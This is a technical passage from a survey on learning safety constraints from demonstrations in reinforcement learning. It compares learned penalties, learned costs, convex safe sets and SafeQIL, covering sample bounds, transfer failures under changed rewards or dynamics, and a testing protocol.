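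*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* criticises the method for staying inside the hull, arguing that a learner confined to mixtures of past behaviour may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest set that can be guaranteed safe, because any policy outside it is forbidden by some constraint consistent with all the demonstrations (Corollary 1). The two positions are compatible, since a learner can leave the hull safely if it has an additional assumption, such as that the true cost belongs to a small known class. The choice between the methods depends on whether one trusts that assumption.

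With optimal demonstrators and linear rewards, the hull eventually contains the best safe policy for the new task. If the true safe set has at most $f$ corners and the new reward comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards, Theorem 3 makes the probability of any loss in return at most $\delta$ after

$$k\ge\frac{\log(\delta/f)}{\log(1-\delta/f)}$$

demonstrations. For $f=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 15,200. Theorem 4 covers demonstrators who choose better policies with exponentially higher probability, but its bound is far too large to be useful. With two features, $\gamma=0.9$ and a rationality parameter of 1, it requires about 3.7 billion demonstrations.

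These numbers concern the return. The safety guarantee needs no minimum number of demonstrators, but it requires accurate feature averages. Theorem 5 bounds the excess cost by $\epsilon$ if each policy has more than $d\log(nk/\delta)/(2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma))$ trajectories, where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of constraints and $k$ the number of policies. With ten features, three constraints, 200 policies, $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 47,000 trajectories per policy.

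#### Comparison with reward learning

In 2024 experiments, Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three reward-based learners. One averaged the rewards inferred from the individual demonstrations. Another inferred separate task rewards and a shared penalty at the same time. The last was given the task rewards and inferred only the shared penalty.

The first test used grids of 100 cells with 20 possible goals and limits on how often the agent could visit ten of the cells. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL was consistently safe, and its return approached the best safe return as it received more demonstrations. Both results held when the goals or the randomness of movement changed. None of the reward learners was safe, even when neither changed.

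The other test simulated a road junction, with five seeds per setting. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to reach a high return. When its optimiser failed to find a policy inside the hull, which happened mostly when the hull was small, it fell back on a controller that stops before the junction. The reward learners usually avoided crashes, since a crash also lowered their reward, but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the task.

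A simpler baseline, which stored the demonstrated policies and picked the best one for each task, matched CoCoRL in the unchanged grid and beat it at the unchanged junction. This baseline may be enough for a user with a fixed environment and familiar tasks.

The experiments are strong evidence against a penalty shared between tasks, but they do not test a separate penalty for each task, which Hugessen and colleagues' reduction would learn.

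### How much more data a constraint takes

Yue and colleagues compare the two ways of handling an unknown constraint in a common setting. The task reward is known, there is no entropy regularisation, and the learner can sample the next state and the expert's action for any state-action pair. For $n$ states, $m$ actions and accuracy $\varepsilon$, their upper bounds on the number of samples are, up to logarithmic factors,

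$$\underbrace{\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,nm}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{to learn a penalty}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2\,nm}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{to learn a cost}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\sigma$ collects further constants. The second bound is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$.

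The difference arises because a penalty only has to make the expert's actions at least as good as the alternatives. Learning a cost also requires finding which alternatives would have earned the expert more reward. An optimal expert would have taken those actions if allowed, so they must violate the constraint. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that estimating these reward advantages multiplies errors in the transition law by up to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The error in the cost therefore contains one more factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ than the error in the penalty, and the number of samples needed grows with the square of this factor.

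The constant $\sigma$ can matter even more. It is roughly inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero advantage, because an action is hard to classify when its expected return is only slightly higher than that of the expert's action. If rewards and costs are at most 1 and the smallest advantage is 0.1, $\sigma$ adds roughly another factor of a thousand at $\gamma=0.9$.

Both results are upper bounds, so the actual difference may be smaller than their ratio. In four gridworlds, the penalty learner did converge in fewer iterations. The bound for learning a cost also requires either a hard constraint or a deterministic expert, so it does not cover experts who must randomise to use all the cost a soft constraint allows.

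### When a penalty is enough

For one task in one environment, the case for learning a penalty is strong. Learning a penalty takes fewer samples and one less level of optimisation than learning a constraint, and it can use the many existing methods for inverse reinforcement learning, including those that work from recorded data alone. It is also easier to tune. Hugessen and colleagues tuned only the penalty's learning rate, choosing between two values for each robot.

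They also argue that the learned penalty can later serve as a cost in a new constrained problem. This requires a limit as well, which one can obtain from the demonstrations. Suppose the learned penalty is $\hat c=\xi c+D\eta$, the true cost times its multiplier plus a shaping term. The shaping term has the same expected value for every policy, so

$$\langle\hat c,\mu\rangle\le\langle\hat c,\mu_E\rangle\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\langle c,\mu\rangle\le\langle c,\mu_E\rangle=b.$$

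Limiting the average learned penalty to the expert's average therefore restores the original constraint. In the one-state example, the penalty is 0.90 and the expert's average penalty is 0.68. When the reward of the second action rises to 3, a learner that keeps the penalty takes that action too often, while one that keeps the limit of 0.68 still takes it exactly three quarters of the time.

This conversion works only if the penalty fits exactly, the task reward is right, and the transition law stays the same. These conditions often fail. When several constraints are active, the penalty contains only their weighted sum, so a learner could exceed one of the original limits and still satisfy the combined limit by staying below another.

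The argument against a penalty depends on these conditions. Even when the penalty fits, it reflects how much the expert stood to gain from breaking the rule in the original task, and in a new task the gain from breaking the rule can exceed the penalty.

### Penalising unfamiliar states

A learner can also use safe demonstrations without inferring a cost or solving a constrained problem. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) proposes SafeQIL for tasks with observed rewards and hidden costs. A classifier estimates how closely a state resembles those in the demonstrations. The learner receives the task reward in familiar states and mostly a penalty in unfamiliar ones.

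SafeQIL also discourages the learner from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the expert's action in a similar demonstrated state. (The paper's formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, the least similar one, so it presumably means cosine distance.) The learner can still gain by returning to familiar states, so one unfamiliar step does not rule out the whole trajectory.

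The method does not need a class of costs, but it assumes that the demonstrations cover the safe states the task requires. Papadopoulos and Vouros tested it on four simulated tasks, each with 40 zero-cost human demonstrations. They compared it with VICRL, which infers a distribution over constraints, and with an imitation learner that ignores the task reward. The table shows mean return and mean cost per episode over three seeds.

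| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitation | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within a boundary | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push a box | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | 7.5 / 0 |

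SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30 to 92 percent relative to the unconstrained learner, but no method came close to reproducing the human behaviour in all respects. SafeQIL matched the human return only in the circling task, and its return was negative in two others. VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL in three tasks but largely failed at two of them.

The limit on values in unfamiliar states seems to make training more consistent, but not safer on average. Without the limit, the mean cost in the goal task was slightly lower, at 29.0, but its standard deviation across seeds rose from 2.7 to 14.0. Even this difference is uncertain, because there were only three seeds. SafeQIL is therefore a reasonable way to reduce costs when little is known about them, but it is not a substitute for a constraint where violations are unacceptable.

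### Choosing and checking a method

The table lists the options by what the user has available.

| Available information | Method | What has to hold | Typical sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that can express the hazard, one fixed task | Learned penalty | The class contains the corrected reward within its bounds | The fit leaves a residual, or behaviour changes when the bound rises |
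| The cost and its limit | Known constraint, learned reward | Some reward in the class explains the expert among permitted policies | The expert's measured cost exceeds the limit, or the suboptimality gap stays above zero |
| Task rewards and a credible class of costs | Learned constraint, preferably from several tasks | The class contains the true cost | The constraint forbids safe demonstrations that were not used in training |
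| Safe demonstrations from many policies, rewards unknown | Convex safe set | Costs are linear in the features, and feature averages are accurate | The optimiser finds no policy in the set, or the return is low |
| Task rewards and safe demonstrations, no class of costs | SafeQIL | Demonstrations cover the safe states the task needs | Low return, or costs that remain well above the expert's |

Whichever method one chooses, the following checks are worth running before deployment:

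1. Run the span test on the available rewards and penalties. If it leaves a residual beyond sampling noise, add the missing feature or a constraint, because more data will not remove it.

2. Compare the expert's measured cost with any limit supplied by hand. An expert who exceeds it may be unsafe, but it is also possible that the cost function or the limit is wrong.

3. Run the learned policy from starting states that played no part in training, and measure every known cost separately. If 300 independent episodes contain no violation, the 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate is still about 1 percent. Small excesses over a soft limit take more data. In the earlier example with an empty and a busy road, the learner's cost was 0.408 and the limit 0.375, and it takes about 2,000 independent observations to separate the two by three standard errors.

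4. Set aside some safe demonstrations, if possible from a whole task, and test them against the learned constraint. If the constraint forbids many of them, it has probably mistaken unfamiliar behaviour for unsafe behaviour. If the true cost is unknown, people also need to inspect a sample of the learner's own trajectories, since a learned cost cannot reveal a hazard that it omits.

5. Double the bound on the reward or penalty and train again. In the two-state example, the learner takes the capped action with probability 0.73 when the penalty is at most 1, and with probability 0.50 when the bound is 2 or 4, so a bound of 2 is enough. Under a hard constraint with entropy regularisation, the probability keeps falling as the bound rises, so a user who needs exactly zero has to remove the action.

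## Checking whether the behaviour stays safe when the task or environment changes

A learner can reproduce the expert perfectly in one environment without having learned the constraint. The corrected reward contains the cost multiplied by a Lagrange multiplier, whose size depends on the task's reward and the transition law. When either changes, the right multiplier usually changes too, but the learner's penalty stays the same.

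Suppose a driver can go fast for a reward of 2 or slowly for 0, with $\beta=1$. On a dry road, going fast causes a skid 40 percent of the time. Each skid has a cost of 1, and the average cost can be at most 0.3, so the expert goes fast with probability 0.75. If we ignore discounting, a penalty $\rho$ per skid reproduces the expert's behaviour when $2-0.4\rho=\log3$, so $\rho\approx2.25$.

On a wet road, going fast causes a skid 60 percent of the time, while the driver's reward and the cost of a skid stay the same. The expert now goes fast only half the time, and reproducing that would require a penalty of $2/0.6\approx3.33$. A learner that keeps the penalty of 2.25 goes fast with probability 0.66, and its average cost is 0.39.

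The learner could also have put its penalty on going fast instead of on skidding. On the dry road, a penalty of 0.90 for going fast has the same effect as 2.25 per skid, so the demonstrations fit both equally well. On the wet road, a learner with the penalty on going fast still goes fast three quarters of the time, which gives a cost of 0.45.

### A penalty that the new task outweighs

Yue and colleagues illustrate the problem with two paths, one of which passes through a forbidden state. In the source environment, where the expert gives its demonstrations, the unsafe path is worth 2 and the safe path 1. A penalty of 1.5 on the forbidden state lowers the value of the unsafe path to 0.5, so the learner takes the safe one. In the target environment, where the learner has to act, the unsafe path is worth 2.5 and the safe path 0.5. The same penalty lowers the value of the unsafe path only to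 1, so the learner takes the unsafe path.

Another worked example uses a grid of two columns and five rows, with a discount factor of 0.7, a goal reward of 10 and a penalty of 3 on a forbidden cell. Entering that cell is worth 1.9 and going around it 2.4. In the target, the goal reward is 20 and movement in four cells is partly random, which makes entering the cell worth 6.8 and going around it 4.0. The failure can also occur without randomness. With a goal reward of $R$ and no randomness, the two values are $0.49R-3$ and $0.24R$, so the learner enters the forbidden cell once $R$ exceeds about 12, an increase of one fifth.

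Their Theorem 5.3 gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of an action under the source reward plus the learned correction, if the expert's policy $\pi_E$ takes over afterwards. Let $Q'(s,a)$ be the corresponding value in the target, with the new reward $r'$, the new transition law $P'$, the target expert's policy $\pi'_E$ and the old correction. The difference is

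$$S=Q'-Q=(I-\gamma P'\pi'_E)^{-1}\big[r'-r+\gamma(P'\pi'_E-P\pi_E)Q\big].$$

According to the theorem, the correction is unsafe in the target if some state has an unsafe action $a_C$ such that, for the expert's action and every other action $a$,

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_C)<S(s,a_C)-S(s,a).$$

In the two-path example, the unsafe path is 0.5 behind at the source. Moving to the target adds 0.5 to the unsafe path's value and subtracts 0.5 from the safe path's, a relative gain of 1. The inequalities show that the target expert's policy is no longer optimal for the transferred reward, because switching to $a_C$ would improve it. They do not establish which action the learner's own optimal policy takes in that state.

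The penalty of 1.5 was arguably smaller than it needed to be. Under a hard constraint and without entropy regularisation, any penalty above 1 explains the expert in the two-path example, and any penalty above 2 would also have been safe in the target. More generally, if rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a penalty above $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds the total discounted reward the agent can collect from that moment on, so it deters a forbidden action in any task that offers a safe alternative.

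This objection is fair, since the theorem shows that some penalties fail, not that all of them must. But a learner that puts such a large penalty on everything the expert avoided will also block harmless routes. The objection also does not apply to soft constraints, because an expert who uses up a positive allowance determines the size of the penalty. A larger penalty would no longer reproduce the expert, even in the source setting.

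### Two tasks without a shared penalty

Proposition 2 of Lindner and colleagues shows that there may be no single penalty that suits both the old task and the new one. The proof uses the earlier problem with two capped actions, where the only permitted policy is to choose between them with a fair coin. In one task, the actions have rewards of 1 and 1, and in the other they have rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose we add the same correction $[x,y]$ to the rewards in both tasks. The coin is optimal only if the two corrected rewards are equal, which requires $1+x=1+y$ in the first task and $x=1+y$ in the second, and no correction satisfies both equations.

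Entropy regularisation does not help, because the fair coin is still optimal only if both actions have the same reward. Consider two entropy-regularised tasks with the same transition law and one active cost $c$. A penalty that reproduces the expert in task $k$ must equal $\xi_kc$ plus a shaping term, where $\xi_k$ is that task's multiplier. If one penalty works in both tasks, subtracting the two expressions shows that $(\xi_1-\xi_2)c$ is a shaping term. But $c$ is not a shaping term, since otherwise every policy would have the same cost and the constraint would have no effect. So a shared penalty exists only if the multipliers $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ happen to be equal.

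In their 2024 driving experiments, Lindner and colleagues learned penalties from drivers who turned left or right, then applied them to a driver going straight. Violations were much more frequent than when the task stayed the same. The researchers think this is probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

### What a learned cost guarantees

A learned cost does not have to outweigh the new reward. Under a hard constraint, any positive cost rules an action out, however much the action earns. Yue and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for actions that would have tempted the expert in both environments. Write $A(s,a)$ for the extra return the source expert would get by taking $a$ in $s$ before returning to its policy, and $A'(s,a)$ for the same quantity in the target. The set of shared temptations is

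$$G=\{(s,a):A(s,a)>0\ \text{ and }\ A'(s,a)>0\}.$$

The overlap assumption is that $G$ is not empty. By Lemma 5.2, a feasible learned cost $\hat c$ then prevents the learner from taking any action in $G$ in the target. The expert avoided these actions even though they would have earned more reward, so they must be forbidden, and $\hat c(s,a)>0$ for each of them. Because the cost limit is zero, any policy that takes one of them with positive probability breaks the constraint.

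We can conclude that $\hat c(s,a)>0$ only if the expert can avoid all cost from every state. Otherwise the learned cost may occur later on the path, and under a new transition law the same action may no longer lead to it.

The lemma does not cover actions outside $G$. Suppose the two-path example has a third path through another forbidden state, worth 0.5 at the source. The expert has no reason to take this path, with or without a constraint, so its demonstrations do not show that it is forbidden. In Yue and colleagues' characterisation, the learned cost of an action is higher than that of the expert's action only if the action would have earned more, so the third path gets no added cost. If the path is worth 3 in the target, the learner takes it. The overlap assumption still holds, because the original unsafe path is in $G$.

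A learned cost can therefore fail too, but for a different reason from a learned penalty. The penalty in the two-path example was in the right place but too small, while here the learned cost is missing from a place where the expert's choices gave no evidence of it. More demonstrations of the same task do not help. Fixing this requires either demonstrations of a task in which the third path would have earned more reward, or adding the cost by hand.

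Alternatively, the learner can forbid any policy that the demonstrations do not show to be safe, as Lindner and colleagues do with their convex safe set. The set's safety guarantee depends only on a policy's feature averages, so it still holds under a new transition law if the limits and the way the costs depend on the features stay the same. However, there may be no policy inside the set under the new law.

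### Soft constraints weaken the guarantee

When the limit is positive, a learned cost no longer forbids any action, because the agent can take a costly action rarely enough to stay within the limit. Yue and colleagues show that changing the reward directly changes the values a penalty has to balance, whereas the learned cost's values depend only on the transition law and the policy. This gives the learned cost an advantage, but not complete protection, because a new reward usually changes the target expert's policy. Their guarantee that a learned cost still prevents the actions in $G$ applies only if the transition law is unchanged and every policy optimal at the source is also optimal in the target.

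One of their examples shows how a change in the transition law can make a learned cost unsafe. Ignoring discounting, suppose each visit to a cell has a true cost of 1 and the limit is 0.8. The direct path visits the cell once, so the expert takes a detour. A learned cost of 0.85 also rules out the direct path, so it explains the expert's behaviour equally well. In the target environment, the move into the cell succeeds only 90 percent of the time. The direct path's true expected cost is now 0.9, still above the limit, but its learned cost is $0.9\times0.85=0.765$, so the learner takes it. Any learned cost between 0.8 and about 0.89 would fail in the same way.

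The demonstrations showed only that one visit would exceed the limit, not by how much. Setting the limit to the expert's own cost, which is zero here, would have kept the learner off the direct path, but it would also have ruled out occasional visits that the true limit allows.

### Experiments with changed rewards and dynamics

In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared the two approaches on four pairs of gridworlds. Each grid had 49 cells, the agent could move in eight directions, and entering a constrained cell incurred a cost of 1. The agent moved at random 5 percent of the time in the source environments and 10 percent of the time in the targets. The goal reward was 1 in every source and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the respective targets.

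The penalty learner converged faster in the source setting, but its policies had costs above zero in the target settings. With the learned costs, the policies' costs in the target settings converged to zero and their returns converged to the expert's. The results are averages over three random seeds.

Part of this test's outcome is easy to predict. If the only reward is at the goal and there is no entropy bonus, multiplying the reward by 15 has the same effect on the learner as dividing the penalty by 15. Someone who knows the new reward scale could compensate by multiplying the penalty by the same factor. The experiment changes the reward and the randomness together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

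A further test in the paper uses the first gridworld with a soft limit of 0.015 and changes only the goal reward. The learned penalty was safe in the target at goal rewards of 1, 1.2 and 1.4, but unsafe at 1.6, 1.8 and 2. The learned cost was safe at all six values.

The pattern was similar for a simulated two-legged robot that had to stay out of a region behind its starting point. The target multiplied the reward by 1.1 and added noise to the robot's observations. The penalty learner stopped breaking the constraint sooner in the source but broke it again in the target. The learned cost transferred better. This test also used only three seeds.

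Copying the policy instead of learning a reward does not solve the problem either. In the 2024 experiments by Lindner and colleagues, a baseline that reused the demonstrated policies became unsafe when the dynamics changed, both in a grid where random moves fell from 20 percent to none and at a road junction where aggressive drivers replaced defensive ones.

### How far the old cost remains close to optimal

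A cost function can keep the learner safe in a new environment by forbidding nearly everything. Yue and colleagues' Theorem 5.7 therefore gives conditions under which a learned cost also leads to nearly optimal behaviour. It assumes that the learner uses entropy regularisation, that the true cost is the same in both environments, and that every policy visits each state with a safe action for some minimum share of the time.

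The theorem measures how suboptimal the correct target policy looks under the learned cost. Up to constants, the bound has the form

$$\varepsilon\;\lesssim\;\max\big\{d^2\sin^2\theta_{\max},\;\varepsilon_1\big\}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the suboptimality that would remain with the new reward and multiplier if the transition law did not change. The term $d$ is the error in the learned cost, excluding any error that is only shaping under the new law, and $\theta_{\max}$ measures how much the two transition laws differ. The proof leaves out the target's multiplier, which should scale $d$, so only the general form of the bound is reliable. The paper states the result for hard constraints, but the result fits soft constraints better because it relies on a finite multiplier, which an entropy-regularised expert does not have under a hard constraint.

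For each transition law, the shaping terms form a subspace of rewards that don't affect behaviour. The angle $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the subspaces for the old and new laws. The smallest principal angle is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. Each further angle comes from the closest pair at right angles to the directions already chosen. If $\theta_{\max}$ is zero, the subspaces coincide, and any error that was harmless under the old law is harmless under the new one.

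We can compute the angle for the earlier example in which the road is equally likely to be empty or busy, whatever the driver does. The shaping terms there are all functions of the road's state. They are combinations of a constant and a vector $u$ that is $+1$ on a busy road and $-1$ on an empty one. Now suppose that the road is busy next with probability $\tfrac12+q$ after going fast and $\tfrac12-q$ after going slowly. Using $\tfrac12u$ as the potential gives the shaping term

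$$\tfrac12\big(u-2\gamma q\,w\big),$$

where $w$ is $+1$ for going fast and $-1$ for going slowly. Since $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular and equally long, $\tan\theta_{\max}=2\gamma q$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, the angle is about 10 degrees and $\sin^2\theta_{\max}\approx0.03$. If the driver's action fully determines the next state of the road, so that $q=0.5$, the angle is 42 degrees and $\sin^2\theta_{\max}\approx0.45$.

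The example also shows how a harmless error in a learned reward becomes harmful. The reward may contain a spurious bonus for being on a busy road. This bonus has no effect as long as the driver cannot influence the traffic, but once going fast makes a busy road more likely, it rewards going fast.

Demonstrations under several transition laws can remove such errors. Villin and colleagues prove that, for experts without constraints, more demonstrations reduce only part of the loss under a new law. The rest remains if the new law makes behaviour depend on aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveals. They collected 100 demonstrations from ten randomly generated environments that differed to a similar degree, then tested the learned rewards under 1,000 unseen transition laws. The worst loss was 0.029 when the learner chose from the start where to request demonstrations,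 and 0.18 when it learned from a single environment. A constrained expert would make the problem harder for an unconstrained learner, because the penalty the learner has to recover generally differs between the training environments.

### When the learned reward transfers exactly

If the cost is known, a constrained learner can impose the same cost limit in the new environment. It then stays within the limit even if its learned reward is wrong, and the error affects only its return. Theorem 4.12 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour covers how accurate the reward has to be.

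They require every reward that the constrained learner could return to produce the same behaviour under all transition laws close to the original one and all thresholds, including thresholds so high that the constraint has no effect. Under entropy regularisation, and given Slater's condition and a reward class that contains the expert's reward $r_E$, this holds if and only if

$$\{\text{rewards the learner could return}\}\subseteq\{r_E+k\mathbf 1:k\in\mathbb R\}.$$

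The learner must therefore recover the expert's reward up to a constant. The proof shows that any neighbourhood of the original law contains two other laws under which the only harmless ambiguity in the reward is a constant. With more than one state and an unrestricted reward class, the condition always fails, because the shaping terms include more than constants (Corollary 4.13). An unconstrained learner also fails if an active constraint changes the expert's behaviour, because the corrected reward then differs from $r_E$ by more than a constant.

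The theorem concerns exact agreement, so a learner that fails the condition may still do well, as the constrained learner with a feature for every cell did in the 36-cell gridworld.

The earlier rank condition (Proposition 4.14) is sufficient for exact recovery. It requires that no nonzero reward in the class be a combination of shaping terms and costs. Checking it requires the transition law and the costs, but not demonstrations or limits. In the 36-cell gridworld, the matrix $D$ of shaping terms has rank 36, and adding the two costs raises the rank to 38. Rewards have 144 entries, so at most 106 independent features can pass. The 20 boundary features pass, with a combined rank of 58. The 36 cell features would fail even without the costs, because they add up to a constant reward, which is a shaping term.

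In numerical work, the smallest principal angle between the span of the features $\Phi$ and the span of the shaping terms and costs $[D,\Psi]$ is a more reliable check than the rank. If the columns of $U$ and $W$ are orthonormal bases for the two spans, the cosine of this angle is the largest singular value of $U^\top W$. If the cosine is clearly below 1, the condition holds with some margin. In the two-road example, where the only feature is going fast, the cosine is 0.87 and the angle is 30 degrees.

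### A test protocol

The user should test the learned behaviour under one change at a time and record the true cost and the return on every run. These tests will produce violations, so the user should run them in a simulator.

1. **Measure the source.** Record the cost of the expert and of the learner under the original reward, transition law and limit.

2. **Change the reward.** Raise the payoff from breaking the rule in small steps until the learner exceeds the limit. In Yue and colleagues' soft-constraint test, this happened between 1.4 and 1.6 times the original goal reward. Then place rewards behind hazards that the expert had no reason to approach, which tests for costs the demonstrations could not reveal.

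3. **Change the dynamics.** Restore the original reward and vary the randomness, the friction or the behaviour of other agents. If the transition laws are available, compute $\theta_{\max}$ for each change, so that one can see whether failures begin at small or large differences.

4. **Change the threshold.** Restore the original dynamics, then tighten and loosen the limit. A learner whose behaviour stays the same has the old limit built into its reward.

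5. **Combine the changes.** A penalty that survives a higher reward and a wetter road separately may fail when both occur together.

The table applies the three changes to the driver from the start of this section. The constrained learner uses the cost of a skid, the current limit and the task reward. The other two learners add their old penalty to the task reward.

| Test | Limit | Cost with penalty on going fast | Cost with penalty per skid | Cost of constrained learner |
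|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reward for going fast raised to 3 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Wet road | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Limit tightened | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

All three learners look the same in the source setting. Changing the reward shows that both penalty learners can become unsafe, but only changing the dynamics distinguishes them from each other. If the limit were loosened to 0.40, the penalty learners would instead be too cautious. They would still go fast 75 percent of the time, giving up return for no gain in safety, while the constrained learner would go fast 88 percent of the time, at a cost of 0.35.

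Detecting the violation under the per-skid penalty takes about 240 independent decisions on the wet road, by the earlier criterion of three standard errors. It takes about 650 after the reward changes, when the excess is only 0.06.
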